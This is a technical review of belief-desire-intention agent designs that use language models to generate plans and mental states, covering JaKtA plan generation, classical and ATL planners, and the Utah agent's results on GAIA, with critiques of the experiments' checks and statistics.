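Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, tested a similar division of labour. When a user changes their mind during a task, the agent has to decide whether to keep, patch or discard each step it has finished. Suppose it has searched for hotels and filtered them by location and then by rating, and the user now wants to be near the airport. The location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it worked on the location filter's results. But a model that considers the rating filter by itself may keep it, since the user's wishes about ratings haven't changed.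 Chowdhury proved that no deterministic policy that considers each step by itself can always avoid both stale results and unnecessary work, because the rating filter would look the same if it were still valid.

In the alternative design, the model only classifies what kind of change the user has made. A fixed procedure then works out the consequences from a record of which steps depend on which. On 188 synthetic problems, GPT-4o recovered 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 stale results when it judged each step separately. When it classified the change once, it recovered all of the savings and reused no stale results. With the same switch, GPT-4o-mini rose from 0% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 100%. On a travel-planning benchmark with less explicit requests, GPT-4o recovered 90% with a single classification.

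These results support using rules to apply the consequences of a commitment or of a change to it. They come from older models, and newer ones might judge individual steps better. The guarantee also requires a correct classification and a complete record of dependencies, so if the model misunderstood the user, the procedure would apply that mistake consistently.

### What the rules leave unchecked

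A rule can check the form of a proposal without checking the model's reason for it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, for example, describes an agent that diagnoses faults in electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a model might attribute this to recent fast charging and hot weather. A verifier checks that this diagnosis is consistent with known failures and that the proposed commands comply with policy, but a wrong diagnosis could pass both checks.

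Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, prove that if such checks are correct and every action has to pass through them, even a mistaken or malicious reply from the model cannot make the agent exceed its authority. The proof assumes nothing about how the model reasons, so it can't establish that an authorised action was a sensible choice.

The robot stays on course with the parcel whether the model favoured the coffee because of the director's rank or because it misread the request, so the reason hardly matters here. It matters more when the rules leave several options open. Suppose the robot has delivered the parcel and has five requests waiting. The model could put the director's request first every time, and each choice would comply with the rules. A reader would notice the pattern only by comparing many entries in the log.

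A designer could require the model to name the belief behind each choice, and reject the choice if that belief isn't in the belief base. This would catch invented facts, such as a deadline that nobody had set. But it wouldn't prove that the model chose for the stated reason, because a model biased towards the director could often still cite a true belief.

R3 also needs an exception for emergencies, because the robot should abandon the parcel if the director has collapsed and needs a defibrillator. But if the model decides what counts as an emergency, it might accept a desperate enough plea for coffee, and the robot would then abandon the delivery without breaking any rule. The log would at least contain the label "emergency", which a person could compare with what the director had said.

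## Plans written at run time for an AgentSpeak(L) agent

The delivery robot could put off the coffee because a programmer had foreseen such a request and written R2 and R3. Otherwise, the robot would have had no rule to apply. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey by Meneguzzi and de Silva (2015), explains that designers gave BDI agents ready-made plan libraries to make them faster, but this also made them less flexible. An agent that can obtain new plans while it runs could pursue goals for which its library has no plans.

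Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, use a language model to write the missing plans. The interpreter adds these to the plan library and runs them like any others. The researchers built a prototype in JaKtA, an AgentSpeak(L) interpreter whose agent programs are ordinary applications written in Kotlin. Battistini's (2025) master's thesis of the same title gives the prompts, some of the generated plans and a larger experiment.

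Once a generated plan is in the library, the door agent's guarantee about deleted beliefs also applies to it. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the plan achieves its goal, or that its conditions refer to anything the agent can detect.

### When the interpreter calls the model

A programmer can request a plan explicitly by writing the action `generate_plan(E)` into another plan, where E is the event that needs handling. Anyone who reads the library can then see where the model will come in. Alternatively, the interpreter can call the model whenever a plan is missing. Ciatto and colleagues express this reactive version as a plan of its own:

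```
-!G : missing_plan_for(G) <- generate_plan(G); !G.
```

The minus sign means that the goal G has failed. If it failed for lack of a plan, the agent generates one and pursues G again.

The paper and the thesis differ on when the interpreter calls the model for a new plan. Suppose the doorkeeper has to open a door that is shut but not locked. P2 and P3 have the right trigger, but both require a locked door. In Ciatto and colleagues' design, the interpreter calls the model whenever no plan is applicable, so the model would write a plan for unlocked doors. Battistini's prototype calls it only if no plan in the library has the right trigger, so here it would just log the conditions that failed, and the door would stay shut.

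In Battistini's tests, the model took an average of about a second and a half to answer, and up to six seconds. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so the agent can continue its other work.

The generated plans must satisfy four constraints:

- No two of them may have both the same trigger and the same context condition.
- They should reuse goals and beliefs that the agent already has, where these help.
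- They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They may use only actions that the agent already has.

The last constraint limits what a bad plan can do. An action needs working code, so the model can't give the doorkeeper the ability to break down the door. If a plan included that action, it would fail because the interpreter would have no code to run. New goals are less of a problem, since the agent can call the model again to get a plan for each one.

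### The prompt and the programmer's descriptions

The prompt contains the goal, the agent's current beliefs, goals and plans, and the actions it can perform. It also explains what a BDI agent is, how AgentSpeak(L) plans work, which constraints apply and what format the answer should have.

A language model may need more than symbols to write a plan. The door agent behaves the same whether its belief is `has(key)` or `q7`, but a model writing a plan with `q7` can only guess what it stands for. Ciatto and colleagues therefore extended JaKtA so that programmers can attach a "meaning", a description in ordinary language, to each goal, belief and action. An `admissible` block describes beliefs and goals that the agent could have but may not have at the moment. The descriptions work as templates, so the program can use a single entry for `obstacle(Direction)` to generate the sentence "there is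 an obstacle to the north" for the prompt.

The interpreter never uses the descriptions, so they need not match the program. For example, Ciatto and colleagues suggest describing the goal `reach(X)` as a situation in which the object "is perceived in [the agent's] surroundings". The description in Battistini's program requires the object to be at the agent's position. A robot that stopped in the cell next to its home would satisfy the first description but not the second.

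### Finding home on a grid

Ciatto and colleagues' running example is a robot on a grid that has the goal `reach(home)` and no plans. It perceives only the neighbouring cells, through beliefs such as `free(north)`, `obstacle(south)` and `there_is(box, north_east)`. They give three plans that a good generator would produce, shown here with shorter variable names:

```
p1   +!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
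p2   +!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)       <- move(D).
p3   +!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)   <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

If the robot is already at the object, p1 applies and there is nothing to do. If the object is in a neighbouring cell, p2 moves the robot there. Otherwise p3 picks a free direction, moves the robot one cell and posts the goal again. Suppose home is two cells to the north. The robot doesn't perceive it at first, so the interpreter selects p3. If p3 happens to move it north, the robot perceives `there_is(home, north)`, and p2 takes it home. The plans use the variable `X` instead of the constant `home`, so the robot could also use them to reach the box.

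The robot has no plan for `?random_free_dir(D)`, which p3 introduces as a new goal. The interpreter therefore calls the model a second time, and Ciatto and colleagues suggest that it might return this:

```
p4   +?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \== here.
```

Plan p4 has no body. Its context condition finds a value for `D`, which the interpreter passes back to p3. Nothing in p4 makes the choice random. An AgentSpeak interpreter normally searches the belief base in order and takes the first match, so if `free(north)` comes first, `D` is north whenever the cell to the north is free.

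This can keep the robot from ever getting home. Suppose it starts in the middle of an open five-by-five grid, home is in the south-east corner, and its beliefs are always in the order Ciatto and colleagues list them, with north first, west before east, and the southern directions last. The robot walks north to the edge and then west to the corner, where the first free direction is east. One cell to the east, the first free direction is west, so the robot moves back and forth between these two cells indefinitely.

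A person watching the intention stack would see `random_free_dir` and expect the robot to explore. The stack is accurate, since the interpreter is pursuing that goal with that plan, but the name describes behaviour the plan doesn't produce. The designer could fix this with a selection function that picks among the matches at random, because AgentSpeak(L) leaves the choice open. In Battistini's version, an action written in Kotlin makes the random choice, and the model only has to use it.

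A misleading name matters more here than in an ordinary agent program, where only people read the names. Battistini's prototype adds each invented goal and the model's description of it to the list of goals included in later prompts. If a model had introduced `random_free_dir`, later plans could rely on it being random.

### From the model's answer to the plan library

The prototype prompts the language model for plans in YAML, a common plain-text data format, because models' training data contains much more YAML than AgentSpeak(L). A conventional parser extracts each plan's trigger, conditions and operations. The interpreter then adds the plans to the library, where a new plan replaces any old one with the same trigger and context condition.

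The prototype also tracks whether the steps of a generated plan succeed. If a step fails, it deletes the plan, though it leaves human-written plans alone. If every step succeeds, it counts the plan as executable. Battistini points out that an executable plan may not achieve its goal, because the prototype doesn't check whether it does. A plan for `reach(home)` containing only `move(north)` would count as executable whenever the way north was clear. The interpreter would then remove the goal, as it does when the doorkeeper's list of steps runs out.

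One of DeepSeek V3's plans achieves its goal but could keep the robot from finishing other tasks. When the robot is at home, the plan executes `stop()`, which the prompt describes as stopping the agent. This did no harm in the experiment because the robot had nothing else to do, but a robot that also had a parcel to deliver would switch itself off on arriving home.

The prototype also ignores the sources of beliefs, because it cannot reliably add them to generated beliefs and asking the model for them would complicate the prompt. An agent combining ChatBDI with this prototype would therefore lose the protection that a condition such as `locked(door)[percept]` gives against mistranslated messages.

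### Beliefs that no sensor can make true

Since the model may invent beliefs, it can write a reasonable-looking condition that nothing in the agent's world ever satisfies. The grid robot's sensors report directions, objects, free cells, obstacles and the positions of nearby objects. If the model writes a plan that requires `path_clear(home)`, no sensor produces that belief, so the interpreter can never select the plan unless another plan adds the belief. Without that belief, the negated condition `not path_clear(home)` is always satisfied, so it can't work as the safeguard it appears to be.

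In Battistini's prototype, a plan like this could also prevent the agent from getting a better one. Its trigger matches the goal, so the prototype doesn't call the model again. The plan never runs, so it never fails, and nothing triggers its deletion.

A plan can itself add an invented belief. The instructions to the model include the example `add visited(current_location)`, which would let a robot remember where it has been. But the grid robot doesn't know its coordinates, and the lower-case `current_location` is a fixed name in this notation, so the belief would be the same in every cell. After adding it once, the robot would believe it had visited whatever cell it was in. The belief isn't grounded in any input and reflects only that a plan once added it.

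DeepSeek V3 invented the most beliefs. In one answer, it declared a belief `visited(Location)` and a goal `explore()` but used neither in any plan, although the prompt requires plans to use every invented belief and goal. The unused declarations only cluttered later prompts. An ordinary program could catch most such errors by checking whether each belief in a condition can come from a sensor, a message or some plan in the library. Ciatto and colleagues leave validating the model's inventions to future work.

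### Twenty runs on one task

Ciatto and colleagues gave four models the task of getting the robot home and ran each model five times. The counts below are averages per run. A misuse means using a declared goal or belief in a way that doesn't fit its meaning.

| Model | Runs that reached home | Plans | Plans that use variables | Invented goals | Invented beliefs | Misused goals | Misused beliefs |
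|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 4.80 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, even though it misused a declared goal once per run on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro never misused anything and wrote only general plans, but it failed four times out of five. So the robot's arrival doesn't show that the plans used `reach` as the programmer intended. GPT-4.1's result is more worrying for someone who reads the agent's goals to predict its behaviour, because a test of the finished robot would not have revealed the misuse.

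The percentages make the ranking of the models look much more certain than it is. A model with a long-run success rate of 60% would still succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 48% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and about 1% to 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were also tested on only one task, so we can't tell whether the same pattern would appear on other tasks.

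Battistini's experiment, with 360 runs, shows how unstable the ranking was. It used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 again but replaced the other two models with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It varied the temperature and the amount of explanation in the prompt. "Remarks" are extra advice from the programmer, such as how to use an action.

| Model | No descriptions | Descriptions | Descriptions and remarks |
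|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Each figure comes from about 30 runs. Battistini left out eight runs in which the interpreter called the model more than once. The agent did not reach home in any of those eight, so generating a plan for an invented subgoal, as in the example with p4, never worked in this experiment.

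DeepSeek V3 went from 40% in the paper to 80% here, the same as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also stopped misusing goals when the prompt contained both descriptions and remarks, though Battistini may have counted misuse differently. The effect of the descriptions is a firmer result. Without them, the robot got home in only two of the runs in the table, both with Claude. The names `move` and `there_is` were not enough for these models, though they look clear to a person.

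The criterion for success was also fairly weak. In Battistini's grid, the robot has an action that returns a random free direction, and a run succeeds if the robot ever lands on the home cell. A plan that moved at random and ignored everything the robot perceived would get there eventually. In successful runs, GPT-4.1's plans took 1,033 steps on average, compared with 33 for the human-written plans and 38 for DeepSeek's. Some of the successful robots may have found home mostly by wandering. If someone had deleted `there_is(home, north)` during such a run, the robot might well have arrived anyway. A limit on the number of steps would have made the experiment a better test of behavioural grounding.

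Both experiments also used a language model to judge how closely the generated plans resembled the human-written ones. GPT-4.1 scored highest in the paper. In the thesis, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the judge, scored highest despite having the lowest success rate.

Newer models have superseded all of these. No one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026, the best of which rival specialised planners on standard planning problems. The 2026 models would probably write plans like p1 to p3 easily. They might still give a plan a misleading name or write one that requires a belief no sensor supplies, and the prototype would accept either mistake.

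### Planning from stated preconditions and effects

Before language models, researchers gave BDI agents new plans by connecting them to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known state to a goal state. In *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents*, Xu, Lumley and colleagues (2024) define when a BDI agent should call such a planner and what it should do with the result. They implemented their method in Jason and another BDI platform.

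The programmer must state what every action requires and what it changes. Xu and colleagues write an action as

act : ψ ← ⟨φ⁻, φ⁺⟩,

where ψ is the precondition, φ⁻ the set of beliefs that the action removes and φ⁺ the set that it adds. If the belief base B supports ψ, the action changes B to

(B \ φ⁻) ∪ φ⁺.

The planner starts from the agent's current beliefs and looks for a sequence of such changes that makes the goal true.

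Earlier, the doorkeeper had no way to open the door after we deleted both `has(key)` and P3. Suppose its programmer has also described an action `fetch_key`, which requires `key_on(hook)`, removes that belief and adds `has(key)`. P2 has the right trigger but isn't applicable, so Xu and colleagues' agent gives the planner P2's context condition, `locked(door) & has(key)`, as a goal. If the agent believes the key is on the hook, the planner returns `fetch_key`. The agent fetches the key, and P2 then applies.

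The planner works only with symbols in the programmer's model, so it can't invent a belief such as `path_clear(home)`. It also can't return a plan that fails to reach the goal according to that model. It can, however, return a plan for a strange goal. If the doorkeeper has the key but the door is already unlocked, P2 isn't applicable, because it requires a locked door. If the agent also has an action for locking doors, the planner will return a plan to lock the door so that P2 can unlock it. Programmers write context conditions to specify when a plan is suitable, and those conditions may not be worth bringing about. By default, the agent uses the condition of the first plan with the right trigger as the planner's goal. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for the closest achievable condition instead, but the doorkeeper might still end up locking the door.

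Xu and colleagues prove that calling the planner never leaves the agent stuck, because at least one rule always determines what happens next. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve its goal. If the planner finds no solution, the agent treats the attempt as a failure under the rules.

Any guarantee about the plan itself depends on the model of the actions. In Xu and colleagues' formal rules, executing an action immediately adds the beliefs listed as its effects. If the key slips out of the doorkeeper's gripper, the doorkeeper will still believe it has the key until a sensor corrects that belief. The proof about the vacuum-cleaning agent had the same limit.

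Xu and colleagues found that connecting the agent to the planner adds little time. Translating 1,000 beliefs into the planner's language took less than 35 milliseconds, and adopting a finished plan took even less. They used randomly generated beliefs and plans and didn't count the planner's search time, so their evaluation doesn't show how often planning lets a failing agent recover. In *Generalised BDI Planning*, Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren (2025) propose a different symbolic architecture, which they report is substantially more efficient than one based on classical planning.

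A classical planner would struggle with the grid robot's task, however good its model of movement, because it needs a known starting state and the robot doesn't know where home is. A programmer would have to add a method of exploration. An advantage of Ciatto and colleagues' approach is that the language model supplied one, in p3-like plans, without a description of the whole grid.

### Plans for every state of uncertainty

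Symbolic methods can deal with some kinds of ignorance. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, describes a tool called ATLantis that writes AgentSpeak plans before the agent starts. ATL is a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ

is true if the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes φ true, whatever the agents outside the group do. The user writes each goal as such a formula and describes the environment in a file. A model checker then looks for a strategy, and ATLantis turns it into a plan.

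Léveillé's example is a game for two players on a grid of four rows and three columns. Both must stand on the treasure and mine it at the same moment, and each can mine only once. They don't know where they start, but each can see along its own row and column. ATLantis generates a separate plan for every possible state of a player's knowledge about both players' positions. What a player knows about a row or column number is the set of values it could still have. There are 15 non-empty sets for the four rows and 7 for the three columns. For two players, this gives (15 × 7)² = 11,025 plans, the number ATLantis generated for one of them.

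The conditions of these plans never overlap, so the player's beliefs always determine a single plan. In that respect, the beliefs have excellent behavioural grounding. However, each plan begins by dropping all the player's existing intentions, and in Léveillé's demonstration the player executes only one action before its beliefs change and it switches to another plan. The rest of the plan is readable on the screen but would be a poor guide to what the player does next. The player's intentions do not persist through small changes in belief, as intentions do in Bratman's account.

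The switching also weakens the guarantee, because a strategy that would succeed if the player followed it to the end may fail if the player keeps replacing it. At one point a player wasted a turn because its new plan was to move into the edge of the grid. The players eventually got the treasure.

Uncertainty weakens the guarantee further. Under the definition Léveillé uses, a formula can hold even if the player needs a different action in each of two situations it can't tell apart, so the player may have a winning move in both without knowing which to make. When the model checker finds no strategy for an uncertain player, ATLantis looks for one that works for some particular values of the unknown facts and uses that. Such a plan is partly a guess about those facts, but it looks the same as the others in the library.

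ATLantis also requires the programmer to describe in the file every relevant variable, every agent's actions and how each combination of actions changes the environment. Léveillé warns that small mistakes in this file can produce plans with unintended behaviour. The environment must be deterministic, nothing new can appear in it, and only one agent can be uncertain. ATLantis generated the plans in just under five minutes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Léveillé tested ATLantis only on this game.

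### What the programmer has to supply

| Approach | What the programmer writes | What follows if this is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in JaKtA | Working actions, and descriptions of goals, beliefs and actions in ordinary language | The interpreter follows whatever plan the model writes |
| Classical planning | Preconditions and effects of every action, and a goal state or plans whose conditions can serve as one | The plan reaches the goal state, provided that nothing else interferes |
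| ATLantis | A complete deterministic model of the environment and all agents, and goals as formulas | A strategy exists, though the agent may not know enough to follow it |

The language model requires the least from the programmer but offers the weakest guarantee. The descriptions it relies on are also harder to test than a planner's model. If the programmer leaves out an effect of `fetch_key`, the planner may fail in a way that points to the mistake, whereas the language model will still produce a plan if `reach` is described loosely.

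Battistini suggests having a language model propose plans and another program accept or reject them. A BDI interpreter could serve as this checker, in Battistini's view, because it gives detailed feedback about which steps failed. But it gives this feedback only after the robot has acted, and it reports no failure if every step succeeds but the robot ends up in the wrong place. The reusable plan templates in Lawton and colleagues' agent include postconditions, which state what should be true afterwards, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) addresses how to test planning claims formally. For `reach(home)`, the postcondition could simply be `there_is(home, here)`, which the robot's sensors can confirm. To reject a bad plan before the robot moves, however, the checker would need a description of what each action does. The programmer would then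 have to write the actions' preconditions and effects, and avoiding that work was one of the main reasons for using a language model.

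## The Utah agent: a language model fills in every mental state

Lawton and colleagues built this agent at the University of Utah and described it in May 2026. A language model writes nearly everything the agent stores, including its beliefs, desire, intention and plan, and a postcondition for every step of the plan. The model also carries out the steps and later revises the plan library. An ordinary program calls the model in a fixed order, stores its answers and runs most of the tests.

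The paper calls the agent "self-aware", meaning that each prompt explains how the program will use the model's answer. For example, when the model writes a postcondition, the prompt describes the available ways to check it and asks for a form that the program can check efficiently.

The paper's running example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and arithmetic. The question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) prints the full question, which specifies that the distance is the minimum perigee (the Moon's closest distance) from Wikipedia and that the answer is rounded to the nearest 1,000 hours. At 20.9 km/h, 356,400 km takes about 17,050 hours, so the correct answer is 17.

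### Seven phases

| Phase | What happens | Result for the Moon question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The model extracts beliefs and a desire from the question | An abstract belief that the task involves a ratio, a concrete belief that the rounding unit is 1,000 hours, and the desire to calculate the running time |
| Formalize | The model turns the desire into an intention with a type and a test for success | Type `compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding`, satisfied when `ground_belief(final_answer) is known` |
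| Deliberate | The model picks a stored plan or writes a new one | A plan with five steps |
| Execute | The model carries out the steps, using web search, a command line and a file reader | `denominator` is 20.9 km/h |
| Verify | The program checks each step's postcondition | `ground_belief(denominator) is known` is true |
| Satisfy | The program checks whether the intention has succeeded | It stops when there is a final answer |
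| Review | After every three intentions, the model keeps, refines or removes stored plans | The plan may change before its next use |

The abstract beliefs, which Lawton and colleagues call schema beliefs, describe the type of problem. They should let the agent reuse the plan for a question with the same structure, such as how many days a snail would need to cross the Sahara. The concrete ones, called ground beliefs, are named for their role in the calculation, so a plan can divide `numerator` by `denominator` whether the question is about runners or snails.

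The plan is a graph that shows which steps must wait for others:

| Step | Task | Waits for | Belief that must be known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Look up Kipchoge's marathon pace | Nothing | `denominator` |
| S2 | Look up the Moon's minimum perigee | Nothing | `numerator` |
| S3 | Divide the distance by the pace | S1 and S2 | `raw_result` |
| S4 | Round to the nearest 1,000 hours | S3 | `rounded_result` |
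| S5 | Give the final answer | S4 | `final_answer` |

S1 and S2 can run at the same time. If a step fails its check, the agent looks for another plan but keeps the same intention. It gives up after a set number of cycles.

Lawton and colleagues designed these checks to stop errors from compounding from step to step, as they can in NatBDI. The program therefore ignores the model's own report that a step succeeded and uses the first of three methods that applies:

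1. If the postcondition has the form `ground_belief(X) is known`, the program looks for a belief named X.
2. Otherwise, the model translates the postcondition and the beliefs into a Prolog program, and a Prolog interpreter evaluates it.
3. If neither method works, the program asks a language model whether the postcondition holds.

The first method handles about 90% of postconditions.

### What it means for a belief to be "known"

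Lawton and colleagues prefer the first method because it uses no tokens and "cannot be hallucinated". That is true of the check, but the value in the belief still comes from a model. The check would pass whether `denominator` contained 20.9, a billion or the words "not found". The same kind of check would also pass for a belief in the paper's sample output whose value is `earth_moon_distance`, a label for a number that the agent has yet to find.

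The door agent also checks only whether a belief is present, but its belief `has(key)` comes from a sensor and is specific enough to check against the world. The name `denominator` doesn't mention Kipchoge. If it held the speed of light, the belief would not be false, since any nonzero number can be a denominator. Abstract names make plans reusable, but they leave out the information someone would need to check the values.

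The check can also reject correct values. If a step finds Kipchoge's pace but stores it as `pace`, the program finds no `denominator` and the step fails. Lawton and colleagues found such failures in their runs. They call them verification false positives because the step reported success but the program's check was negative.

The same weakness affects plan review. The review prompt includes a record of whether each intention was satisfied, and an intention counts as satisfied once `final_answer` has a value. When nobody grades the answers, a plan that consistently produces wrong ones could look successful.

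*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a stronger postcondition check than the Utah agent's first method, which checks only the agent's own store. After an agent changes a database, for example, a verifier reads the database to see whether the change took effect. It returns true or false, or unknown if the evidence is inconclusive. A comparable verifier for S1 could reopen the web page and look for Kipchoge's pace.

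### The run that searched for the speed of light

In one run, the agent started with no stored plans and wrote its own for the Moon question. Its first search was for "speed of light in km per hour", and its final answer was 0.0003561723 hours.

Lawton and colleagues don't list the checks from this run, but we can infer much of what the agent did from its answer. Dividing the Moon's average distance, 384,400 km, by the speed of light, about 1.079 billion km/h, gives 0.0003561723 hours. The agent had calculated how long light takes to reach the Moon, about 1.3 seconds, and it almost certainly used the average distance instead of the minimum as well. Its division was correct, but it didn't round the result, which would have become zero.

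According to the paper's algorithm, the program adds a step's results to the belief store only if the step passes its check. The speed of light came from a lookup step and ended up in the calculation, so that step must have passed if the program followed the algorithm. If this plan had the same postconditions as the plan above, the checks would have gone as follows:

| Belief | Value | Is it known? | Is it right for the question? |
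|---|---|---|---|
| `denominator` | About 1.079 billion km/h | Yes | No, this is the speed of light |
| `numerator` | 384,400 km | Yes | No, this is the average distance |
| `raw_result` | 0.0003561723 hours | Yes | No, though the division is correct |
| `rounded_result` | 0.0003561723 hours | Yes | No, nobody rounded it |
| `final_answer` | 0.0003561723 hours | Yes | No |

The first method probably made these checks, because it handles nine out of ten postconditions, but a language model may have approved some of the steps instead.

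Lawton and colleagues describe the agent's answer as five orders of magnitude away from 17. But the 17 stands for 17,000 hours, so the true answer is nearly 50 million times larger than the agent's.

The paper also gives two explanations of the error. In one passage, the run "failed at retrieval", and in another, fetching the speed of light is an example of a bad plan. If the plan asked for the speed of light, the search worked correctly, and checking the result against the step's instructions would not have revealed the error. That would have required comparing the plan with the original question.

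The agent's stored numbers seem to have had behavioural grounding, since the answer follows exactly from them, but they were the wrong numbers for this question.

Lawton and colleagues had good reason not to rely on the model's own report of success. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models irrelevant search results and tested whether they would search again or open one of the useless pages. The models correctly searched again about 15% to 30% more often when the results appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed that they had run the search themselves. An independent check can avoid this bias, but it also has to examine the content of the result.

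### Differences between the description and the program

According to the first-phase prompt, the model's abstract beliefs will feed an NLI matcher like NatBDI's. The agent has no such matcher, so its "self-awareness" is wrong on this point. The error may do little harm, because the language model that picks the plan can use abstract descriptions too.

A more serious problem is that two of the sample beliefs are named `target_entity`, one for the distance to the Moon and one for Kipchoge's speed. When the agent stores a new belief, it overwrites any belief with the same name. If it treats the initial beliefs the same way, the second would erase the one about the Moon, but `ground_belief(target_entity) is known` would still be true.

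The intention and the plan don't match well either. The intention requires the plan to find `earth_moon_distance`, `kipchoge_pace` and `rounded_result`. The plan uses only the last of these names and stores the other two values as `numerator` and `denominator`.

Finally, the plan is supposed to be general, but S1 names Kipchoge and S2 names the distance between the Earth and the Moon. The plan's context conditions require only a ratio, a value from an external source and rounding to the nearest 1,000. A question about a snail could meet all three conditions, and the agent would then look up Kipchoge's pace and still pass the check on `denominator`.

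Lawton and colleagues may have shortened or tidied these examples for publication, but the plan probably comes from a real run, because its identifier contains a timestamp from April 2026.

### Results on GAIA

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Run | Stored plans at the start | Attempts per question | Correct answers |
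|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | Up to three, with feedback on wrong answers | 7 (13.2%) |
| Seeded | 52 | One | 5 (9.4%) |
| Non-seeded | 0 | One | 5 (9.4%) |

In the simulation, the agent answered six questions correctly in the first round, one more in the second and no others in the third. Lawton and colleagues take the extra answer as evidence that repeated self-correction works. However, the non-seeded run had nearly the same conditions as the first round and produced five correct answers, so a difference of one question could easily be chance. A score of 5 out of 53 is compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 20%.

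None of the runs used Qwen3-8B without the BDI loop, so the results don't show whether the loop helped. Lawton and colleagues designed their test program to accept other agents, so this comparison should be fairly easy to run.

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) offers a rough substitute. It reports that the same model, without further training, scored 28.1% on GAIA's easiest level and 35.9% with ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. These tests left out questions with attached files and used a language model to mark the answers, whereas the Utah test required an almost exact match. The percentages imply 39 questions. Even if all five of the Utah agent's correct answers came from this smaller set, it would have scored only 13% on it.

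The BDI loop may therefore have lowered the model's score, but the tools also differed. The Utah agent's web search returned only snippets, while the ReAct agent could read whole pages. This difference probably explains only part of the gap. In the study that reported the ReAct figures, removing page reading from a trained version of Qwen3-8B lowered its average over all GAIA levels from 38.8% to 33.0%.

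*KAIJU* (2026) includes the kind of comparison that the Utah study lacks, testing an agent that plans with a graph of steps against a ReAct agent. The graph-based agent scored 21.4% on 42 of the easiest questions and the ReAct agent 19.0%, a difference of one question. Across all 127 questions, the scores were 15.7% and 12.6%. A plan graph therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it helps.

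### Was tool use the bottleneck?

Lawton and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on poor tool use, and argue that the scores do not measure the value of BDI itself. Bad retrieval was the most common failure in their traces. The agent also often searched the web when it should have read a file that came with the question.

A small model can do better with the right training and tools. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge search results more objectively and placed it in a system with a better search process. With both changes, it answered more than 80% of the easiest GAIA questions correctly.

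However, choosing between a file and the web is part of planning, which the BDI loop was supposed to improve. The speed-of-light run may also have failed because of its plan rather than its search tool. If tool problems make the scores unreliable, the scores can't be evidence for or against the loop.

Other systems have now almost solved this benchmark. On the leaderboard for GAIA's private test questions, an entry from June 2026 scored 97.85% on the easiest level and 93.36% overall. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for its public questions, which they consider "no longer informative". The June entry combined several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so its score is of little use for comparing the Utah agent's BDI loop with other designs.

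### What the traces show

The Utah agent saves a file for every run with the question, the expected answer, the tool calls, the score and the final beliefs, desires and intentions. Lawton and colleagues used these files to find where runs had failed. For example, they found plans whose later steps never started because an earlier step had stored its result under an unexpected name.

The traces also show the difference between two wrong answers to the Moon question. With stored plans, the agent looked up Kipchoge's pace and the minimum perigee and answered 16.95. The paper gives the unit as hours, but the calculation makes sense only in thousands of hours. GAIA's scoring rejected both this answer and 0.0003561723, but the traces show that the agent with stored plans only failed to round its result. A check that `rounded_result` is known would not have caught this error, because it doesn't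 test whether the number was rounded.

A ReAct log would also have shown the search for the speed of light. The Utah agent's trace also records what each number is for and which step was supposed to produce it, which makes a long run easier to diagnose. But the trace saves only the final beliefs, so if one value has overwritten another, a reader has to reconstruct the earlier one from the tool calls.

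### Giving one agent's plans to another

Lawton and colleagues argue that an agent can pass on what it has learned by exporting its plan library. Their main evidence is that a new agent did better on the Moon question when it started with the 52 plans from the simulation. But the simulation used the same 53 questions, so the new agent probably received a plan written for the Moon question. The result suggests that a stored plan can help when the same question comes up again, but not that it helps with a different question, such as one about snails.

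Lawton and colleagues suggest that the seeded run did no better overall because the library and the questions overlapped too little. But both runs used the same questions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The poor quality of the plans may be a better one. The simulation had answered only seven questions correctly, so most of the stored plans had probably never led to a right answer.

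Earlier work found better evidence that agents can share experience. *Memp* (2025) gave procedures learned from GPT-4o's runs to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which then did better at planning trips. *Agent KB* (2025) gave agents a shared store of experience. On the easiest level of the GAIA benchmark, five of the six models tested improved, but the sixth fell from 47% to 40%.

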